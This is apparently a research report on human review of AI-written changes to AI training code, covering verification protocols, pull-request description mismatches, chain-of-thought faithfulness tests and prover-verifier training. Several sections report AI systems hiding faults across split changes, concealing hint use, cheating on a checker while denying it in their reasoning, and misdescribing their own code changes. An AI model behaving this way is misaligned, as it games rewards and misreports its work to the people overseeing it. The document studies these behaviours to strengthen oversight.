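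The system depends on trust in the submitter, so PyTorch would offer automatic approval only to maintainers who are already allowed to approve changes to the affected files. The maintainer's own reading matters more when the code is AI-written, because the maintainer may be the only human who reads it. The system also depends on how RADAR judges risk. The one-line reward change in the first section would look harmless to a system that relied on the size of a diff.

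A second planned tool, narrower than the first, would use AI to check each diff against a fixed list of questions that people forget to ask, such as whether the change adds a new public interface. The playbook presents the tool as a complement to human review, not a replacement.

### How many checks are enough

Splitting a change gives the reviewer several small judgements to make instead of one large one. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc studied when this helps a person who must decide whether to accept a claim from a large language model (LLM) when they could not have worked it out themselves. In their protocol, the LLM (the prover) supplies the claim and its details, and the person (the verifier) asks for one detail at a time and checks it. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it only after enough checks have passed.

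Suppose, in an invented case, that each check passes a sound part of a change 98% of the time and catches a fault half the time. If the reviewer accepts only when all n checks pass, the chances are:

accept a good change = 0.98ⁿ

accept a bad change = 0.5ⁿ

| Number of checks | Good changes accepted | Bad changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 50% |
| 2 | 96% | 25% |
| 5 | 90% | 3% |
| 10 | 82% | 0.1% |
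| 20 | 67% | about one in a million |

More checks improve soundness but reduce completeness. In this example, checks beyond the fifth add little soundness, and going from five to twenty sends back another 23 of every 100 good changes.

These figures assume that the checks are independent and that each could expose the fault, but neither is guaranteed in code review. A reviewer who has misunderstood the purpose of a change may overlook the same fault five times, so five checks would be little more likely to catch it than one. And if the change has five parts, with one check for each, only one check could find a fault confined to a single part. The reviewer would then accept the change 46% of the time (0.98⁴ × 0.5), not 3%.

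The paper's theorems require each check to have a known chance of rejecting a false claim, whatever has happened earlier in the conversation and however the LLM answers, but the checks need not be independent. The paper's main example is a conference schedule that an LLM claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement in advance and draws one at random for each check, so the LLM cannot steer the checks away from a conflict. But if there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks only one, each draw has a 1% chance of picking that one. An organiser who carries out each check correctly 90% of the time would need more than 300 passed checks to keep the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%.

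Small checks can still be better than one big check because people make fewer mistakes on small ones. The paper compares two ways for a person with a fixed amount of effort to check a matrix product. The targets are to accept at most 5% of wrong answers and at least 90% of right ones.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted, at most | Right answers accepted, at least | Meets both targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
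| Multiply the matrices in full | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five Freivalds checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

Full multiplication would be a perfect check if the person never made a mistake. Each of the five smaller checks is weaker but easier to do. The result depends on how hard each task is assumed to be, and no people took part in the study. When Zhang, Foster and Sedoc halved the assumed mental load of the full multiplication, it also met both targets and had better figures for right answers. Splitting a change is therefore worthwhile only if the parts are much easier to judge than the whole.

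The guarantee also covers only a single review of a fixed claim. When a change is rejected in code review, its author usually revises it and submits it again. If a faulty change has a 3% chance of passing each review, and it goes through ten reviews without the fault being removed, the chance that it passes at least once is about 26%. Resubmitting a change takes an AI far less effort than reviewing it takes a human, so reviewers should be more suspicious after repeated attempts.

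The researchers tried a looser version of the protocol in which one model questioned another. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of the correct first answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15% of the wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. The questioning was informative on the first test but useless on the second, where the verifier probably knew too little to pick good checks. The models did not use checks with known error rates, so the results neither confirm nor refute the theorems, but they are a reason not to count each question as evidence.

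### When each part is harmless

Splitting fails completely when the fault lies in how the parts work together. In this invented Python example, one function loads training examples from a file and another leaves out the first ten, which the developer keeps for testing:

```python
def load(path):
    return read_examples(path)     # a new list every time

def training_set(path):
    examples = load(path)
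    return examples[10:]           # a copy without the first ten
```

An AI proposes two changes to make this faster. The first stores the list, so that the program reads the file only once:

```python
@cache
def load(path):
    return read_examples(path)     # the same list every time
```

The second avoids making a copy:

```python
def training_set(path):
    examples = load(path)
    del examples[:10]              # remove the first ten from the list
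    return examples
```

Either change is correct on its own. With only the first, the program works on a copy, so the stored list stays intact. With only the second, the program deletes ten examples from a list that it reloads on each call. With both, every call deletes ten more examples from the stored list. If the training program calls the function at the start of each pass through 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them are missing by the hundredth pass. The program doesn't crash, and a test that calls the function once will succeed.

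A reviewer who judges each change against the original code cannot find this fault, because neither change is faulty on its own. The pair would pass twenty such checks 67% of the time, as often as a good change does, so passing would be no evidence that the pair is sound. An AI that wanted to hide a fault could deliberately split it across two changes.

The conference schedule avoids this problem because its list includes requirements about pairs of sessions. For example, two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. A reviewer could likewise check the parts of a change in pairs, but five parts make 10 pairs and twenty make 190, and some faults appear only when three parts are combined. Software also has no complete list of requirements.

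Reviewing the changes in order is an easier remedy. A reviewer who checks the second change with the first already in place can find the fault, even though the crucial word "cache" is not in the second diff. The submitter could help by noting that the second change relies on getting a new list each time. A test that calls the function twice would also expose the fault.

The PyTorch team also plans to name owners for areas of the code, people who understand how the whole area works. A change would have to wait until the owner endorses it or, if the owner does not respond, until a deadline passes. An owner who remembered approving the cache last week might notice what the second change does to it.

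### An agent that must make one change at a time

Some self-modifying AI systems now have similar rules. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) introduced ELITE, a coding agent that rewrites its own program while the underlying model stays fixed. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, ELITE does not use benchmark scores to decide which changes to keep. The model proposes seven improvements and implements each in a separate copy of the same parent program. It then reads the results and writes one new version that combines the ideas it judges compatible.

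The prompt for each separate copy requires "exactly one focused behavioral intervention", which may change only the components it needs. It also forbids changes to tests and to the system that evaluates the agent. Software enforces part of this by checking that each version runs, keeps the required interfaces and alters only permitted files. In one run, these checks rejected 7 of 48 versions. One included a change to a forbidden file, and the other six were rejected by mistake.

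No human reviews the changes, but the researchers later tested some of the versions on 60 real programming tasks. The parent version had solved 60% of them. Six of the seven single-change versions from one round solved between 76.7% and 83.3%, but the seventh solved only two tasks (3.3%). A focused change can evidently still break almost everything, but if it is kept separate from other changes, it is the only possible cause of the damage.

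Separation also seems to have helped the model choose what to keep. In one run, one version's editing tool guessed which text the agent meant when it couldn't find an exact match. Asked to replace `timeout_s` in a file that didn't contain that name, the tool replaced `timeout_ms` instead. In the combined version, the model kept the useful part, tolerating stray spaces at the ends of lines, and left out the guessing.

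When the model instead implemented all seven proposals in one step, the final agent averaged 72.1% across three benchmarks, compared with 76.1% for the full method. The 72.1% figure comes from a single run, so the gap may be partly due to luck. Combining the parts still caused problems. In the run the researchers examined, two of seven combined versions failed a stricter automatic check, one for using tools in the wrong order and one for exceeding a limit on calls. Twice, a combined version that passed solved fewer tasks than its predecessor.

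### Whether reviewers can keep up

PyTorch's rules all depend on people having enough time to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

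Each reviewer's load also doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than humans did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The additional pull requests were larger than earlier ones, and larger changes are harder to check.

The company did not have to undo or repair a larger share of its merged changes. This is some evidence that the thinner review did little harm, but it counts only the faults people noticed. Faults in training code may go unnoticed because they may only make a model slightly worse, whereas users often complain about faults in a web service. The evidence also comes from only one company, where developers had AI tools without spending limits and chose when to start using them.

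Other maintainers report similar pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people and found that 77.8% had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analyzed leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had risen while human review comments per line had fallen. The rate was far lower still for accounts that run fleets of automated agents.

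### How well people understand code they did not write

The rule that a submitter must own every line assumes that reading AI-written code gives a person enough understanding to answer for it. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method alone, wrote another with a chat model, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults in all three, such as a reversed condition or an off-by-one number, and asked the participants to find them.

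| Code | Faults found | Average time spent | Wrong markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with the model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

People who had worked with the model understood the resulting code much better than code they had never seen, which supports PyTorch's decision to make the submitter read the code first. But they missed 20% of the faults, compared with 11.5% in code they had written themselves. A second reviewer usually hasn't seen the code before, as in the last row, and would miss about a third. If the two missed faults independently, about 7% would get past both, compared with about 4% when the submitter had written the code alone. The true figures would probably be higher, since a fault hard for one person to see is often hard for the other.

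Participants who copied more of the model's code and pasted more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find each fault. Ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially. The task took 14.5 minutes on average with the model and almost 25 without it, but the screen recordings show no sign that participants spent the saved time on extra checks.

Memory explains part of the difference. Participants credited remembering the original for 59% of the faults they found in their own code, compared with 34% of those they found in code made with the model. The methods were tiny, and everyone knew there were faults to find. The experiment did not include coding agents, which can change many files while the person does something else. Several participants expected the gap to grow with larger tasks.

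Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless, and propose testing comprehension directly. Independent auditors would pick a piece of AI research work and question the people responsible, who would have to answer without AI help. At least one of those people would have to thoroughly understand each aspect of the design, the implementation's behavior and the process that produced it. They would not have to explain the trained model's inner workings beyond what the field already knows. A team that failed would have to stop work on that contribution, and on any release that depends on it, until it could show that it understood the work.

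An audit would cover a whole contribution, which may span many pull requests, so the auditor could ask how the cache and the deletion in the Python example affect each other, which no single diff shows. Auditors would examine only a sample, so they would miss most individual faults, but they could still find that a team no longer understands its own code.

The playbook tells reviewers to put their questions to an AI, the same kind of system that wrote the code, and take only the unresolved ones to the submitter. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of the developers surveyed already used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Asking the AI first saves the submitter time, but a reviewer who accepts its answer without looking at the code has checked only the AI's explanation of it.

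## Whether the stated reasons are true: 23,247 pull requests and tests of model reasoning

A rationale can be false in two ways. It can misdescribe the change, for example by mentioning a test the AI never wrote. It can also describe the change correctly but give reasons that had nothing to do with why the AI made it. An explanation is faithful if it matches what it describes, so the second kind of rationale is faithful to the change but not to the AI's reasons.

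Suppose an AI deletes 200 examples from a training set and says they contain errors. A reviewer can check the examples for errors, but the diff won't show whether the AI deleted them for that reason or because they taught the model to refuse certain requests.

The true reason for a change matters because most checks are partial, and a reviewer who knows what the author was trying to do can better judge where to look for side effects. If the reviewer could check everything about the change, the reason would hardly matter, just as nobody needs to know why a program found a valid proof.

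### Descriptions that do not match the code

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared the description with the code in 23,247 pull requests to public software projects. The coding agents OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code wrote the pull requests.

The researchers could not read them all, so they gave each one a consistency score between 0 and 1, based on three signals:

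- scope, or whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed;
- file types, or whether the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests, are among the files changed;
- task type, or whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix.

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

File types count most because they give the most concrete evidence. If a description mentions new tests and the diff touches no test files, something is wrong.

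Two of the researchers also labelled 600 pull requests by hand as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. They set the threshold for high inconsistency at a score below 0.61, which fitted these labels best. They later labelled 374 more pull requests with low scores, for a total of 974.

In the full set, 406 pull requests (1.7%) fell below the threshold. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406. Claude Code's rate of 0.9% is based on only two pull requests below the threshold.

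Of the 974 hand-labelled cases, 432 were at least partly misaligned. The researchers sorted these into eight types, and three types made up 86% of them:

| Type | Share of the 432 | How a reviewer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The description claims changes that are not in the code | 45.4% | Look for each claim in the diff |
| The description leaves out significant changes | 22.0% | Look for each edit in the description |
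| The description is a placeholder or generic text | 18.8% | Read the description |

Omissions are less common than false claims but probably more dangerous in a change to an AI system. A reviewer who looks for a promised test soon finds that it is missing, but the description gives them no reason to look for an edit it doesn't mention. Omissions were also the most common type in refactoring, which is meant to reorganise code without changing what it does. Reviewers may read such changes quickly because they expect no new behaviour.

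### What the score missed

In the hand-labelled sample, the score caught only 55% of the pull requests that the researchers had labelled misaligned, and 26% of those it flagged were false alarms. These rates imply that 42 of the 600 pull requests in the sample were misaligned and that the score missed 19 of them, or 3.3% of those it passed. If the same share of the passed pull requests in the full set were misaligned, about 4.6% of all the pull requests would be. This is a rough estimate, partly because the sample contained more low-scoring pull requests than the full set did. Both figures also leave out pull requests that were only partially misaligned.

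Some false descriptions would always score well, because none of the three signals depends on what the code does. For example, the AI-written data loader from the first section might come with a description that is the right length, mentions the right files, and states that training will run faster. The description would score just as high if the code also dropped the last example in every file.

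### Whether false descriptions led to rejection

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Part of this gap comes from the mix of agents, since Copilot wrote more than half of the inconsistent pull requests and maintainers accepted its pull requests less often in general. If they had accepted each agent's inconsistent pull requests as often as its others, the acceptance rate for inconsistent pull requests would have been about 69%, still about 41 percentage points above the actual rate. Gong and colleagues also found a gap after controlling for the agent, task type and size of the change.

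Even so, maintainers may have rejected these pull requests for other reasons. The researchers advise reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". This advice suggests that some descriptions announced work the agent never finished. A maintainer would have to reject an empty change even if its description were accurate. Agents may also write worse code in the pull requests they describe badly, and the study did not measure code quality.

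Maintainers took an average of 55.8 hours to merge the inconsistent pull requests they accepted, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. But a few extreme cases seem to have inflated the first figure. The breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 merged inconsistent pull requests, and these took about 34 hours on average. For both the 55.8-hour and 34-hour averages to be right, the remaining three must have averaged more than 800 hours. The consistent pull requests in the same breakdown took about 13 hours on average, so a difference remains, mostly among pull requests from Codex.

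Maintainers also merged 115 of the pull requests with mismatches, so a mismatch often did not prevent approval. It is unclear from the data whether they missed the mismatches or noticed them and decided that the code was good enough.

### The evidence reviewers say they want

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least 10 AI-authored pull requests. Each answered matching questions about human-authored and AI-authored changes.

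| Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because of an explanation | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| Blocks a change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves such a change and records the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

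Respondents rarely considered an explanation enough to approve either human- or AI-authored changes, and the difference between 15.9% and 8.8% could be chance. The clearer difference is that fewer accepted tests as a sufficient reason to approve AI-authored changes, and more relied on their own reasoning. They still used tests to investigate AI-authored changes more often than human-authored ones. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code," and some complained that AI-written tests were superficial.

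Respondents also said that when an AI had written a change, they spent less of their review time understanding its purpose from the description and more running the code. About a third wanted a person to state that they could explain and maintain the AI's change, twice the share who wanted this for human-authored changes. That requirement is close to PyTorch's rule that the submitter must own every line.

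The survey records what people say they do, and their actual decisions may differ less between human and AI work. The question about human authors always came first, on the same page, which may have encouraged respondents to give a contrasting answer about AI. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions.

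### Testing a model's account of its own reasons

Many models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning in ordinary language, before they give an answer. It looks like a record of why the model chose the answer. To test whether it is, researchers give the model a reason of their own choosing and see whether the model mentions it:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the question again, this time with a hint that points to a wrong option.
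3. If it switches to the hinted option, the researchers infer that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues. They showed in 2023 that cues such as the position of the correct answer in earlier examples, or an expert's supposed opinion, could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some later models denied seeing hints that they used.

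In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models trained to reason at length. Young reports that when hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so more detail did not mean that an explanation was more truthful.

Chen and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. When this training led a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of cases. An AI that has learned to exploit a flaw in its reward might likewise fail to mention the flaw when explaining a change it proposes.

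### Results from newer models

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each model's reasoning showed that its answer depended on the hint. The rate at which it did ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

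A second judging method first searched the reasoning for telltale words, such as "professor", and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Three other models then judged the cases with no match. The two methods often disagreed about the same reasoning:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer earlier | 35.5% | 68.6% |
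| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question name this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor hint shows why the definition matters. The models almost always mentioned the professor, but in nearly half the cases Claude Sonnet 4 did not find that the answer depended on the professor's opinion. A model could mention the opinion and then give other reasons for the same answer, as a programmer might mention a benchmark in a pull request without admitting that the whole change was designed to raise the benchmark score.

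These rates do not show that models have become more truthful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took both tests, and scored 74.8% in this one and 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably made the models more likely to mention them. The judging and the version of the model may also have differed.

A reviewer who sees only the final answer learns much less. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the influenced responses acknowledged the hint in the reasoning, but only 28.6% did so in the answer. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though a short answer to a multiple-choice question would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. A submission may also omit a deciding factor just to be brief, and the reviewer would still not know about it.

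### Whether an omission makes the reasoning false

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones, because a model cannot put everything that influenced it into words. They replaced reasoning that had failed a hint test with three dots and asked for the answer again. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. In those cases, the model had been relying on the reasoning even though it did not mention the hint.

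They also sampled many explanations for each question. With the professor hint, one small model had almost a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the single explanations were incomplete, not false. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its explanations would do equally well:

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

For the other two models, the chance stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in attached data or in a visual mark beside the answer.

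The distinction is more useful for understanding how models reason than for reviewing their proposed changes. If an AI removes training examples to raise a benchmark score but cites only errors in those examples, the reviewer doesn't learn the real motive, whether or not the rationale counts as false. The reviewer could ask for several independent explanations and compare them, which might reveal some omissions.

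Other tests measure whether each reasoning step contributes to the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models and found that in general-purpose ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason, 74% to 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks. An unnecessary step can still be true, and some of the tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, may need little reasoning.

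Reasoning can also be useful to a reviewer when it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. OpenAI found that models that thought for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and that asking follow-up questions helped further. More recently, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

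### The rule against grading the reasoning

OpenAI has a policy against rewarding models for reasoning that looks honest, though this would be an obvious remedy. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (CoT stands for chain of thought and RL for reinforcement learning) explains that a model could earn such a reward by leaving incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning and still misbehave. OpenAI says its earlier research showed that this can happen. The policy therefore keeps the reasoning away from the models that score outputs during training.

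OpenAI later discovered, using a new automated system, that it had broken its own rule. During some of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, the graders' input had included the reasoning. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

An outside review, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The reviewer describes a scenario that the published evidence would not rule out. If the model mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of those episodes, and the grader marked it down each time, the model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while its score on general tests of monitorability stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that the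 training had made the models hide anything of this kind at perhaps 3%.

Anthropic made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function for Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

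These were mistakes in how companies trained AI systems, which review of changes to training is supposed to catch. Redwood Research expects such mistakes to become more likely as developers hand more of AI development to AIs. An automated search eventually found OpenAI's, which suggests that a narrow rule such as "no grader may see the reasoning" is easier to enforce with software than by asking reviewers to remember it.

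### Keeping the submission apart from the private reasoning

The rule seems to conflict with training an AI to write submissions that people can follow. Such training rewards what the reviewer sees, so if the reviewer sees the reasoning, the model is rewarded for making it look good.

The usual reply is to have the model write two texts. It first reasons in private, where nothing it writes directly affects its reward, and then writes a submission for the reviewer, which the developer can reward for clarity. This complies with OpenAI's rule, but it works only if training on the submission does not change the reasoning.

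A 2025 research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The researchers gave the model puzzles and a program that checked its answers. They made all the program's stored answers wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating, for example by opening the program and copying the stored answer. Another model read the explanation given with each command, but not the private reasoning, and lowered the reward if the explanation mentioned reading the program.

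As training went on, the private reasoning also mentioned this less often, although no grader had seen that reasoning. The model kept cheating. It sometimes opened the program's file and wrote in the same turn that it could not see the code. The model passed 82.6% of the puzzles with the penalty and 93.8% without it.

The researchers suggest two causes. The same weights produce the reasoning and the submission, so a habit learned in one can spread to the other. The submission also depends on the reasoning, so when the reasoning avoids a subject, the submission is more likely to avoid it too, and training then reinforces both.

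To address the shared weights, they trained one model to reason and another to write the output. In a simpler task, where they penalised a single word in the output, this sometimes kept the word in the reasoning, but results varied widely between runs. In the discussion below the note, one of the researchers proposed a further change to deal with the second cause. Let r_task be the reward for solving the task and r_look the reward for how the output looks. Let g_reasoning and g_output be the changes to the weights that would make each text more likely. The ordinary training step is:

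(r_task + r_look) × (g_reasoning + g_output)

The proposed step removes the reward for appearance from the reasoning:

r_task × g_reasoning + (r_task + r_look) × g_output

With separate models, the one that reasons would learn only from whether the task succeeded. The note does not report a test of this version. Using two models made the training runs about 30% longer, and the researchers estimate that it would at most double the computing needed to generate text.

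The experiment shows that the separation can fail, but not how often it would fail in a large model. The cheating was easy and needed little reasoning, and the researchers chose a reward that would encourage concealment. A commenter on the note expected less spillover in models that separate their reasoning from their answer more clearly. Redwood Research still thinks that spillover may reduce monitorability more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI.

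A model's incentive to hide information depends largely on what the developer rewards. In the experiment, the model lost reward for an honest disclosure. A reward for short functions or clear names would not give it that incentive. The prover-verifier method in the next section also takes into account whether the answer is correct. But if human reviewers tend to reject submissions that admit a weakness, and their decisions become the reward, the model again gains by leaving the weakness out.

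A developer could still let a monitor read the private reasoning and block suspicious changes, as long as the monitor's verdicts never affect training. That condition can be hard to meet because developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of earlier ones. If a developer trained the next model only on work that had passed the monitor, including the reasoning, that model would learn from reasoning that had raised no suspicion, even though no grader had scored it.

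## Training answers to be checkable: OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment

A developer can also train a model to write answers whose errors a weaker reader will notice. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a large model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The prover's reward depended on both whether its answer was right and how convincing it was, so a convincing wrong answer did not count as a success. They then tested whether people also found the solutions easier to check.

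### A game between two networks

The idea comes from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which describes a game between two neural networks, a prover and a verifier. The verifier had to answer a yes-or-no question and earned a reward for the right answer. The prover sent it messages and earned a reward whenever the verifier answered yes, even when the right answer was no. The prover therefore had a reason to mislead the verifier whenever the right answer was no, so its messages were useful only if the verifier could check them.

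In one test, the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a plus sign of a particular colour, but it could look at only part of the image. The prover could see the whole image and sent the verifier coordinates. After training, the verifier looked at that spot and based its decision on what was there. When the image contained no such plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the patch that most resembled one, and the verifier rejected it.

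The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The verifier still rejected all or nearly all false claims. Another verifier, trained with a prover that always cooperated, accepted every false claim. High accuracy during training would not have revealed this weakness. Anil and colleagues warn that a verifier can score well without checking anything, by spotting a "tell", a habit in the prover's messages that gives away the answer.

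They also found that the order of moves matters:

- If the prover commits to its strategy first, the verifier adapts to it. Any informative message would help the verifier answer no when it should, so the prover does best by sending messages that contain no information.
- If both choose at once, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores all messages, because neither gains by changing alone.
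- If the verifier chooses first, it has to expect that the prover will look for the most convincing message under its rule. It does best with a rule that no false message can satisfy.

Game theorists call the last arrangement a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier. A code reviewer is in a similar position to the verifier when a project sets its standards for accepting changes before anyone submits one.

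### Completeness, soundness and the theorem

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to problems with many possible answers. Let x be a problem and z a proposed solution, including its reasoning and final answer. Let c(x, z) be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. The prover is a single model that writes a solution h(x) in its helpful role and a solution s(x) in its sneaky role.

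The researchers want two properties:

- Completeness: for every problem x, c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every prover p of the same kind, if c(x, p(x)) = 0, then v(x, p(x)) = 0.

Completeness in this sense requires the helpful prover to be right every time and to convince the verifier. Kim and Lee (2026) object in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that a model can get some problems wrong and still give checkable solutions to others. Their definition requires only that the verifier accept the correct solutions.

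The verifier's utility is

R_V = −½ E[ l(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x))) ] − ½ E[ l(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x))) ]

where E is the average over problems and l is a loss that is zero only when the score equals the truth. The prover's utility is

R_P = ½ E[ r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x))) ] + ½ E[ r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x))) ]

where r is a reward with two conditions. A solution that fits its role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) always earns more than one that does not. Among solutions that fit their role, a higher score from the verifier earns more.

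According to the theorem, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they form part of an equilibrium in which the verifier moves first. It is easy to show that completeness and soundness imply such an equilibrium, because the verifier then has no loss to reduce, the helpful prover already gets the top score, and every wrong solution scores zero whatever the sneaky prover writes.

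For the other direction, suppose the verifier gives some wrong solution a score above zero. The sneaky prover's best response is to submit such a solution, which lowers the verifier's utility. A verifier that moves first and foresees this would choose a rule that scores every wrong solution zero. The verifier would also lose utility by rejecting the helpful prover's correct solutions. The helpful prover gains by replacing any wrong solution with a correct one.

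### Which assumptions real models break

The proof assumes that a prover can write any solution, so the sneaky prover always finds a wrong solution that the verifier accepts if one exists. A real model finds only some of these solutions, and its outputs are partly random. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium when the players are neural networks. In practice they look for a helpful prover that is usually right and a verifier that rarely accepts a wrong solution found by a limited search.

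The proof also assumes that a perfect verifier is possible. Kim and Lee state this assumption in their proof of a similar theorem, where the verifier can reach its highest utility because a perfect classifier exists. When a weak reviewer has to check a difficult change, this assumes away most of the problem. A perfect classifier could also accept a correct answer supported by gibberish, because correctness here depends only on the final answer. Any readability must therefore come from the verifier's limits during training, which the theorem does not describe.

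The assumption also matters because an average loss of zero means no errors on any problem. Once some errors are unavoidable, a low average can hide a problem on which the verifier is fooled every time. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that the original game by Anil and colleagues has a similar weakness. The theorem about that game holds only for a restricted set of strategies, and without the restrictions an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. Hammond and Adam-Day's version makes the verifier minimise its worst error instead of its average error.

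### The training loop

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that had been trained on human-written mathematics but had not gone through the full training of a chat model. In the main experiment, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover. The problems came from GSM, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, and from 100,000 similar problems generated with ChatGPT. The researchers split all the problems in half so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same one.

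Each round had two phases:

1. The verifier learned to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones. Its examples came from the untrained prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. The prover learned by reinforcement to convince this verifier. For each problem, its prompt assigned it one of the two roles at random. The sneaky prompt asked for a subtle flaw that changed the answer, and told the model not to point it out.

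Both models then went back to their starting weights, and only the collected solutions carried over to the next round. The next verifier trained on the tricks that had fooled the previous one, so the sneaky prover had to find new tricks.

### A worked example of the reward

The prover's reward compares several solutions to the same problem. The researchers subtract the average score from each solution's score to get V′. Let k be 1 in the helpful role and 0 in the sneaky role. Then:

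reward = (2c − 1) × (2k − 1) × V′, if V′ is above zero

reward = −1, otherwise

Suppose, for simplicity, that the prover writes the same four solutions in both roles and that the verifier's scores average 1.0:

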